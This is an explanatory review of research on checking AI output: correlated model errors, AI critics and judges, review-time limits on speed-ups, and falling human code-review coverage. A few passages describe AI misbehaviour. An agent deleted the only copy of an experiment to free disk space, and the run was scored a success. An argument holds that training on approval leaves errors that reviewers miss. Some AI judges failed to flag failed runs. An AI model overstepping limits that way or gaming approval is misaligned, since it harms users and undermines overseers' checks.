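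AI models often make the same mistakes, but how often depends on the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or architecture. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time in one pair and 2.1% in another. The choice of which model reviews another's work therefore matters.

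*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models' legal knowledge and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Shared errors partly explain why the vote did worse, but weaker models can also outvote a strong one.

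*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the human range comes from other research, and any group of forecasters will err in the same direction when an event surprises all of them.

All of these studies compare answers, and reviewing is a different task. When given the working, a model may still catch a mistake it would have made itself. But relying on that model as the only check seems risky.

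### The 90% interception claim

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe their company's financial analysis product, in which AI critics, often running on a different company's models, can reject other agents' work. The paper claims that the system catches over 90% of errors before users see them.

The critics asked for changes in 392 of 522 sessions, and in 351 of those (89.5%) the user didn't reject the final result. The figures above 90% also count the 130 sessions in which the critics found nothing to correct. The company measured something closer to user acceptance, because nobody checked the outputs against the right answers. An error that the critics and the user both missed counts as a success, and a false alarm counts as an error caught.

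The first group of critics dealt with 344 of the 392 sessions, or 87.8%. The final critic then dealt with only 7 of the remaining 48, or 14.6%. This could mean that the critics share blind spots, although the company says the remaining problems were mostly unclear requests and matters of taste, which no critic could resolve.

The paper assumes that the layers fail independently and notes that its formula gives the observed rejection rate of 7.9%. That match is not evidence of independence, because the formula multiplies the layers' miss rates, each measured only on the work that reached that layer. It would give the right total no matter how often the layers missed the same errors.

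Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also ran a small test using an accounting task with a known answer. The full system got it right in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for a single model. When they asked the single model to verify five correct answers, it changed three to wrong ones.

A checker can therefore add errors as well as remove them, which affects who should check last. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, summarise a model by Zhong in which the reviewer with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced should decide last. Suppose an AI reviewer fixes 90% of errors but spoils 3% of correct outputs, while a person fixes 80% and spoils 1%. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the two reviewers' misses are independent, 1.7% are wrong after both checks when the person goes last and 3.2% when the AI does. The person should therefore go last, even though the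 AI catches more errors. If the AI spoiled fewer correct outputs, the best order could be reversed.

### Errors that survive human approval

People are useful second checkers partly because their blind spots differ from an AI's, but training can erode this advantage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They write about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument applies to any work that people judge by how good it looks.

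Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 74 and miss 26. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Of the 28 errors left, reviewers catch about 9 and miss about 19. Fewer errors get through, but reviewers now catch only about a third of the errors instead of about three-quarters.

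A manager who sees that review finds 9 errors where it used to find 74 may well drop it. This could even be the right decision, since Lijo's break-even error rate rises when errors take longer to find. But the lower count does not show that the AI now makes hardly any errors.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for the effect but do not measure its size. It should be weaker where training rewards something other than approval, such as code that passes good tests. They also accept that in most fields later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. A firm can learn from errors that surface within a week, but errors in a thirty-year contract may surface too late.

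### When one final check is enough

An AI chain relies on a single final check. In the 20-step task with no self-repair, that check must catch and repair about 72% of faulty products to match the results of checking every step and catching 80% of errors. A firm might accept a somewhat lower rate because a single check is cheaper.

Some reviewers fall short of 72%. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues tested six AI judges on software runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the failed runs. GPT-5.5 flagged 82%, but its published precision implies that it also flagged more than half of the successful runs. No judge identified the exact step of the first mistake in more than 27% of failed runs, which makes repair harder. Newer models may do better than these six.

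If runs are cheap, though, the firm can have the agent do the task several times and keep the best result, without anyone having to find the mistake. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to judge runs, and using it to choose among several attempts raised success on one computer-use benchmark from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method replaces the intermediate checks with a final one that involves no human review. It works only if the agent gets the task right at least some of the time and the model can identify the successful attempts.

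A final check is also hard to do without. In AI-Q, even a perfect check of the researcher's notes would miss any errors the orchestrator made afterwards. A reader who compares each claim in the finished report with its source can catch errors from any stage, as long as the source is available. A wrong assumption behind a forecast is much harder to spot at the end, so it makes sense to review the plan as well, since Wang and colleagues found that faults tend to enter early and are often bad decisions about how to do the task.

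A final check cannot undo an irreversible step. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. To prevent the loss, a person would have had to review the deletion before it happened.

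## Timing studies and surveys of the review burden

How long a check takes partly determines whether a firm checks every step, only the last one or none. Some of the best figures come from GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI built to test AI models on professional work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slides and design files. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimate in *GDPval* that an experienced professional needs an average of 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI model's attempt. The professionals estimated the task times themselves, and other experts in the same occupation checked their estimates. The review time comes from software that logged how long graders took the first time they saw a task.

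### A ceiling on the speed-up

If a perfect model did the work instantly but the firm still had an expert review every output, each task would take 109 minutes instead of 404, a speed-up of about 3.7 times (404/109). No improvement in the model can raise that number while every output gets a 109-minute review.

Real models fall short of the ceiling because some of their outputs fail review. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert then does the whole task by hand, which gives

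average time = model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

where w is the share of outputs that graders preferred to a human expert's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 39%, so the average task took 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12. The expert could also ask the model to try again after each failure, which does better if w is high enough:

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed-up without review | With review, one try | With review, repeated tries |
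|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o made the work slower. With these review times, a model saves time only if more than about 28% of its outputs pass.

The 1.12 speed-up for GPT-5 is probably too low, because a draft that loses to an expert's work may need only small repairs. Lijo calculates that if repairs took no time, the speed-up would be 3.56, so the true figure is between 1.1 and 3.6. When experts looked again at the losing outputs, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", which suggests a figure well above 1.1.

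Newer models pass more often. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 38.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as the experts, or up to 37 minutes per task. If review takes as long as before, that implies a speed-up of about 1.5, or 1.8 if the expert does something else while the model runs. Even a model that never failed would be limited to a speed-up of 3.7.

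Review may no longer take 109 minutes. Better drafts need fewer comments, but someone still has to open the source files and redo the important calculations. The figure was also rough to begin with. Graders ranked two or more pieces of work and wrote detailed justifications, so an ordinary reviewer with one draft might be faster. But graders could also see a human's version of the same task, which makes errors easier to spot. Many firms also review human work. If a supervisor would have spent 109 minutes on the expert's version, the task takes 513 minutes without AI and the ceiling on the speedup rises to about 4.7.

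A firm might want to thin out review because it takes up 96% of the total time when GPT-5's draft is good enough to use. Reviewing half of the outputs would double the ceiling on the speed-up to 7.4, and dropping review would give the speed-up of 90 in the table.

Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing outputs bad or catastrophic, so roughly 18% of all its outputs were unfit for use. If review catches all of these, skipping it saves 109 minutes per task but lets through 18 unfit outputs per hundred tasks. Skipping review therefore saves time overall only if each unfit output takes less than about 10 extra hours to deal with later. With a newer model that produced fewer bad outputs, skipping review could save time even if each one took longer to deal with.

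None of this requires weak links, because each GDPval task stands alone. But when steps are linked, the firm can also save time by reviewing only the finished product. Suppose AI does ten such tasks that feed into one another. Reviewing all ten takes 1,090 minutes, compared with 4,040 to do them by hand, so the speedup is still at most 3.7 times. With only a final review, the maximum would be 37 times if that review took 109 minutes, the same as for a single step, or about 12 times if it took three times as long.

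### Timing developers at work

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 real issues in their own open-source projects. Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). This result is now mainly of historical interest because it reflects the AI tools of early 2025.

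The trial also recorded how long developers spent fixing their code after a reviewer had looked at it. In Lijo's re-analysis of the 230 issues with this figure, these fixes took 14.9 minutes per issue with AI and 9.7 minutes without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from slightly less repair time with AI to about 12 minutes more. These figures include only the developers' repair time and exclude the time reviewers spent reading.

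METR (2026) ran a follow-up with newer tools, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to the blogger Dubach. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have slowed them down. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and 30–50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks it likely that AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

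METR also found that it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. This makes review harder to measure, because these developers presumably spend much of the day checking the agents' work.

### When checking takes as long as doing

The review ratio is the time it takes to check an output divided by the time it takes to produce it by hand. In GDPval it is 109/404, or 27%. If we ignore the model's own time, reviewing everything still saves time as long as

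review ratio + share of outputs redone by hand < 1

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, argues that this ratio decides whether AI pays in a regulated firm. Ahuja measured the accuracy of four AI models on six kinds of document work typical of financial services, using mostly synthetic documents, but did not time any reviewers. The claims about the ratio are therefore argued rather than measured.

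One of the tasks was to copy twelve fields, such as the management fee, out of a fund's offering document. If a person needs 20 minutes to find them but only 4 minutes to compare the AI's answers with the passages it cites, the review ratio is 0.2, and the work goes five times as fast even if the person checks every field. The models made no errors on this task, so there was nothing to redo.

In another task, the models had to decide which regulatory category a client belonged to. The answer is short, but to check it a reviewer has to apply the rules to the client's figures again. If deciding takes 20 minutes and checking takes 18, the ratio of checking time to deciding time is 0.9. The models got about 11% of these answers wrong. Adding 0.11 to 0.9 gives slightly more than 1, so the firm would do better without the AI.

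Ahuja's own answer key shows how hard such work is to check. It put one client in the wrong category, although the client's figures fell below all of that category's thresholds. As a result, two models were marked wrong for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. The key had passed all of its automated checks, and Ahuja found the error only after noticing that a result looked implausible.

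Dropping a check therefore saves the most time in judgement-heavy work, which is also where the AI made more mistakes in this comparison. A firm that follows Lijo's rule will accept more errors in such work, because they take longer to find.

Firms can instead try to check fewer items. Ahuja calculated what share of the AI's output a person would have to review to keep errors to 1% of items:

- With a plain tool it was 100%, because the tool gave reviewers no way to tell which answers were doubtful.
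- When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 tests.
- When the tool also checked its own work, the share was 44%, but errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 tests and the tool took 2.3 times as long as the plain one.

AI could also shorten each check by showing the reviewer where to look. Some US state agencies have an experienced caseworker check decisions about food benefits before paying out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that in one state a check of income alone took under 5 minutes and a broader check took about 7.5. In a simulation, checking the cases with the highest predicted risk cost about seven times as much as combining those predictions with AI flags for specific discrepancies. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags point to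 real errors and that checking a flag takes 5 minutes, compared with 10 to search one part of a case. Real reviewers might find the flags less useful.

The states' interest in these checks has more to do with money than with AI. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The states now bear more of the loss from an error, and many want more review, as the economic models would predict. Some have also considered leaving the programme.

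### More output at a lower error rate

The number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls, if volume grows enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agency whose applications triple because of AI while better screening halves its error rate. If it used to approve 20 harmful applications out of 1,000, it would now approve 30 out of 3,000.

This isn't necessarily a bad trade, since useful approvals may have tripled too. Naito replies that the absolute number of failures is what matters where errors can do severe or irreversible harm. That seems too strict when the extra approvals bring large benefits, such as new medicines.

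Weak links make the volume effect worse. Suppose a software release works only if every change in it works. With 10 changes that each have a 2% chance of being faulty, the release works about 82% of the time. If AI halves the error rate to 1% but triples the number of changes to 30, the release works only about 74% of the time.

More volume also leaves less time to review each item unless the number of reviewers grows. Naito shows that hiring helps less than one might expect when the workload compounds. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years.

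Volume can also jump much faster than that. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. Naito cites evidence that patent review weakens when examiners have less time. Examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This evidence is about human work under time pressure, so it doesn't depend on AI or on weak links.

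### What reviewers say

Surveys can cover things a timer can't, such as whether people feel they are reviewing properly. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They emailed 28,130 people and used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%. Different people saw different questions. About 1,000 to 1,200 answered the questions about using AI for review, but only 242 to 322 answered each question comparing the present with the time before AI-assisted coding.

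These last questions are the most relevant to whether review is thinning out. Some are about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are added to the product.

| Experience | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
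| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| A change I wanted to review went in without my review | 19% | 14% |

The first four differences are statistically significant, but the last isn't. Developers therefore report reviewing less carefully, but they report no clear change in how often they miss the chance to review at all. A colleague may have reviewed the changes they missed, so this doesn't measure review coverage. More than a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

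Of the respondents asked, 78% said using AI to review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't. If anything they found it slightly harder, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. The 68% is also weak evidence that reviews are faster, since Lijo notes that developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

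Newman and colleagues also interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads. One said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". The interviewees complained that authors keep repeating the same mistakes, but 32% of survey respondents said this now happens less often, while 24% said it happens more often. The busiest reviewers' accounts may therefore overstate the problem for most people.

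*Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers a wider range of workplaces but has a much smaller sample, with 239 valid responses out of 261, from people in 31 countries. The researchers recruited by email and through LinkedIn, so a single response rate can't be calculated. About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. These answers are consistent with measurements from the software vendor Faros, cited in *Vibe Coding* (2026), in which review time grew several times faster than developers' individual gains.

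The same respondents said they were stricter with AI-written code. About 52% said they would probably accept a human's rewrite without further explanation if it passed the automated tests and supposedly left the program's behaviour unchanged, but only 20% said the same of an AI's rewrite. The real gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation. The cases were also hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would.

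These answers are compatible with those Newman and colleagues collected, because reviewers may want to look harder at each AI-written change and still have less time to do it. Much of the extra work comes from authors who submit code without explaining or testing it, which saves them time but takes up even more of the reviewer's time. Such an author is like the firm that pays only a quarter of the loss from its errors.

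In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a much larger body of opinion, drawn from blog articles and Reddit threads rather than a survey. They collected 38,709 of these, took a random sample of 3,100 from the relevant recent ones, and had an AI model label the claims. From these labels they built a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them, three of which practitioners dispute. The theory's main claim is that AI can make review better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises the work.

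This is useful as a list of possible causes, but the number of people who mention a problem online doesn't show how common it is. Some of the articles come from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written others. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as something for others to test. They turned to opinions partly because logged review data gave opposite results depending on how they counted.

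In Newman and colleagues' survey, the most popular strategy was to expect authors to review their own work before submitting it, with or without AI, which 27% of respondents put among their two most helpful. This moves some of the checking back to the author, so it could reduce the reviewer's burden without reducing the total amount of checking, if authors take it seriously.

Neither survey tested whether linked work gets less review. The closest evidence comes from Newman and colleagues' interviews. One developer said code now changes so fast that it is very hard to know which parts depend on which. Another said their team has several interdependent changes under way at once, so a reviewer can't tell what will happen when they are combined. Linking steps gives firms a reason to check more, but if it also makes errors much harder to find, firms could end up checking less.

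## Records of code review in companies and open-source projects

The most direct evidence on whether people are checking less AI output comes from the logs of GitHub, the site where many software teams keep their code. But a reviewer who reads a change closely and has no comments looks the same in the logs as one who approves it without reading it.

### A company that doubled its output

A study by He and colleagues followed a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

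Total volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers acting as reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent approval (a human approval without any written comment) | about 50% | about 50% |
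| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 310. People had reviewed about 89 of the original 100 and now reviewed about 211 of the 310, so the amount of human review more than doubled. But the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The number of reviews with a comment rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer could do only a fixed amount of careful reviewing and just clicked "approve" on the rest.

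Careful review also got slower. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of code) to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The wait across all changes fell in 2026, which He and colleagues attribute to more changes bypassing careful review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and approving them automatically.

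### What merges and reversals miss

He et al. found that the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. You might expect that share to rise if reviewers were letting more bad code through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only gradually, from 91% to 85%.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality here because reviewers decide which changes get merged. If they approved everything, the rate would be high even if the code were bad. Reversals are better evidence, but they happen only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Reversals also don't capture code that works now but will be hard to modify later.

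Rising volume also makes the reversal rate look better. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reversals per developer had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so reversals made up a smaller share of the total.

He and colleagues also tested whether AI-written changes contain more mistakes by checking whether their authors soon returned to fix bugs. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of code for one project) than after merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were just busier. A direct comparison of the two effects found a difference of 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test is loose because the data don't show whether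 a fix touched the same files, and a colleague may have made the repair.

Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than new features (2.1 times) or pull requests overall (1.8 times). Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or to fix new ones. He and colleagues can't tell which because they didn't have the company's issue tracker. Their evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they could easily have missed a slow decline.

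Thinning out human review may let more defects through. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. That study predates AI coding, and automated reviewers may now catch some of the defects that people miss.

### Reviewers didn't single out AI code

He and colleagues' data are evidence against the simplest over-trust explanation for the fall in coverage, which is that reviewers let AI-written code through because they thought it was reliable. They compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review (the difference was 0.2 percentage points), received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review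 to merge.

The fall in coverage is compatible with AI-written and other changes getting the same treatment within each month. Suppose people review 90% of all changes one January and 65% the next, by which time AI writes most of them. A typical AI-written change is then much less likely to get a review than a typical change was a year earlier.

The shortage of reviewing time therefore seems to have affected every change in the queue, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The comparison is imperfect because the company decided which changes to label as AI-written and may have used AI for safer ones. Reviewers may also have trusted the automated reviewer too much, which would reduce human review of all changes alike.

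### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked at 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author gave it a formal review within eight weeks.

Human review coverage stayed near 80% for changes without detected AI use. It was usually lower for changes with detected AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Coverage was lowest for 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026.

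The eight-point gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each project by its number of regular contributors. By that measure, coverage in June 2026 was 78% for both ordinary and AI-written changes. Suppose two projects have equal numbers of contributors, and one reviews 80% of its changes of each kind while the other reviews 60%. Each merges 500 ordinary changes, but the first merges 100 AI-written ones and the second 900. If we count changes, coverage is 70% for ordinary changes and 62% for AI-written ones, because the project that reviews less merges most of the AI-written changes.

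Bodkin and colleagues' monthly figures also make it possible to calculate coverage across all changes, which they don't report:

| Changes included | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 76% | 68% |
| All except those from the 42 fleet accounts | 77% | 77% |
| Only projects active in every quarter studied | 76% | 78% |

Almost all of the overall fall in the share of changes reviewed comes from a few very busy accounts, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet accounts. These accounts' share of merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%, and most of their recent changes were in projects that weren't active throughout the study. Established projects kept reviewing about as large a share of changes as before, unlike the company that He and colleagues studied. Bodkin and colleagues define fleet accounts by volume alone and didn't check how much of the accounts' code AI wrote.

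The depth of review is harder to judge. In early 2024 reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand lines of code in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026 this had fallen to 1.8 for changes without detected AI use and 1.4 for changes with it, partly because changes got longer. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 to 600 lines, so comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.4 to 1.1. Reviewed changes with detected AI use also got about 1.1 comments each.

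The fall per line is worrying if the extra lines contain logic that someone needs to read. If many are boilerplate or come from automatically generated files, which the line count includes, the fall per change is a better guide. Reviewers may also have left small complaints about style to automated tools.

The comparison between AI-written and other code is also imprecise. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the study, and they call this a minimum because many tools leave no trace. The group without detected AI use surely contains a lot of AI-written code. Its steady coverage is encouraging for both kinds of code, but its falling comment rate doesn't show how reviewers treat human-written code.

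### Why other open-source studies disagree

Other studies of open-source projects seem to show that AI-written code gets far less review, or that it gets more. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, divided pull requests from popular projects into three groups according to who opened them and whether an AI agent was involved:

| Who opened the change | Merged with no comment or review from another person |
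|---|---|
| A person, without a detected AI agent | 20% |
| A person, with an AI agent | 79% |
| An AI agent's own account | 2% |

The figure for people working with AI agents was even higher, at 87%, when the contributor had written none of the project's existing code. Among people working without AI, newcomers got the most scrutiny, as they usually do. Gao and colleagues suspect that people used AI for easier tasks, but they didn't test this. They also didn't link different usernames belonging to the same person, so some apparent newcomers may have contributed before.

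The difference between 79% and 2% probably depends largely on which account submitted the change. Gao and colleagues ignored comments by the change's author. If a developer asks an agent for some code, checks it and submits it from their own account, the developer is the author and the check isn't counted. If the agent submits the code from its own account and the developer comments on it, the developer counts as another person, even though they may have done the same check.

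Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review and 84% had no visible human participation. They note that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment. Gao and colleagues used the same collection of AI-written pull requests, AIDev, so the two results don't independently confirm each other.

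*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that AI-written code gets *more* human review. In 278,790 conversations about particular pieces of code across 300 projects, people's reviews of AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds than their reviews of human-written code. Zhong and colleagues counted code as AI-written only if an agent's account had opened the pull request. In Gao and colleagues' data, those are the changes that almost always get a human response, so the two results don't really conflict.

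Conversations about AI-written code were longer on average, but their length also doesn't show how many changes were discussed. If 21 of 100 AI-assisted changes and 80 of 100 other changes each led to one conversation, Zhong and colleagues' averages would give about 41 rounds of discussion for the AI-assisted changes and about 141 for the others.

More rounds don't necessarily mean more scrutiny either. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it couldn't. The exchange ran to 16 turns and ended with the reviewer complaining that the agent should have said so before offering.

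Bodkin and colleagues found a gap of about eight points, which disappeared under contributor weighting. Gao and colleagues found a far larger gap. These results could both arise if most projects treat AI-written changes much like any others, while a minority merge large numbers of them with little recorded discussion.

Reviewers' accounts fit this reading fairly well. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% of surveyed practitioners said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. Reviewers can be stricter about the changes they review while leaving more of them unreviewed.

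### Where the extra code piles up

If human work is the bottleneck, AI should raise the amount of code people write much more than the amount of software they finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. (Demirer also co-wrote the paper on AI chains.) They compared how activity changed for each developer who adopted an AI tool and for a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI.

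With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents combined, they estimate these increases:

| Output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

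In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work by a person. The pattern in the table fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, then at this elasticity even unlimited code would raise that output by only 26%.

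This is good evidence of a bottleneck after the code is written, but it doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. The figures count pull requests when developers open them, so the gap between 2.5 and 1.3 includes review, testing, deciding what to build and preparing a release. Some of the extra code may also have been less valuable. A developer who uses AI to try ten ideas and keeps one will have many more commits and perhaps no more releases, even if reviewers cause no delay.

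The releases figure comes from a much smaller group than the others, because Demirer and colleagues could include only developers who had made a release shortly before adopting the tool. The data also cover only public projects. They calculated the elasticity by fitting a weak-link model to the pattern, so it isn't independent evidence of weak links.

That model also rules out the response that matters most here, which is shipping AI work unchecked. When AI work needs review, the model counts only the part that a person reviews, so nobody can gain by shipping the rest. But review limits output only while a firm requires it for everything. At He and colleagues' company, people merged changes that nobody had reviewed, and merged pull requests per engineer more than doubled.

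### Do weak links explain the fall?

The growth in volume more than explains the fall in coverage at He and colleagues' company. If each reviewer had reviewed the same number of changes as before, coverage would have dropped from 89% to about 43%. It fell only to 68% because reviewers took on more work. This explanation holds whether or not one bad change can spoil the others.

The output target probably contributed too, because it rewarded merged pull requests, and a careful review adds nothing to the reviewer's total and delays a colleague's. Established open-source projects, which have no executive setting such targets, didn't show the same fall in review coverage. But they differ from companies in many other ways. For example, a maintainer can ignore a stranger's contribution for months, which would be awkward with a teammate's. He and colleagues couldn't isolate the target's effect on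 review because the target applied to everyone from the same date.

The company had a cheap alternative in automated review, and within months of the target, more changes were getting an automated review than a human one. Automated review can make human review less worthwhile even if the software is mediocre. If 4% of changes are faulty and the automated reviewer catches half of the faults, a person reviewing next will find a fault in at most 2% of changes. Under Lijo's rule, that rate could be low enough for human checking to stop.

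Whether this is a good trade depends on what the software catches. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. But AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each. Automated review is useful, although someone has to read and reject the other 73,000 AI suggestions. AI reviewers rarely reviewed code written by AI agents in this sample. When they did, 94% of the conversations involved an agent reviewing its own code, which makes shared blind spots likely.

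Weak links could have contributed in two ways, which are easy to confuse. One link is between writing and reviewing. Code is of little use until someone has reviewed it, so faster writing makes review the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues study this link, and something like it almost certainly operated at the company He and colleagues studied. But it exists wherever firms require review, even for unrelated product descriptions.

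The other link is between the pieces of work, as in Kremer's model, where one faulty part ruins the product. This link makes each check more valuable, so it should discourage cuts to review unless it also makes delays much more harmful. None of these studies measured how strongly the code changes depended on one another, so they can't show which effect was larger.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

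A change to a payment library may affect every product a company sells, while a change to an internal dashboard may affect only the dashboard. A researcher could score each change by how much other code depends on it, then compare how review coverage shifted for high- and low-scoring changes as AI use grew.

The comparison would have to hold reviewers' workload constant. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimate was 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the older code is also more tightly linked, its reviewers faced less extra work, and that alone could have kept review coverage from falling. He and colleagues don't report coverage by repository age.

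Suppose the number of changes per reviewer doubles in both kinds of code, and coverage starts at 90% in both:

- If volume is the whole explanation, coverage should fall by about the same amount in both, perhaps to 70%.
- If linking mainly makes checks more valuable, coverage should fall less in the tightly linked code, perhaps to 80%.
- If linking mainly makes delays more expensive, coverage should fall further there, perhaps to 60%.

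Only the last result would support the claim that interdependence itself leads firms to thin out review. The researcher should also measure comments and reviewing time, because a company that requires approval for changes to its payment library may keep review coverage at 100% even after reviewers stop reading the code.

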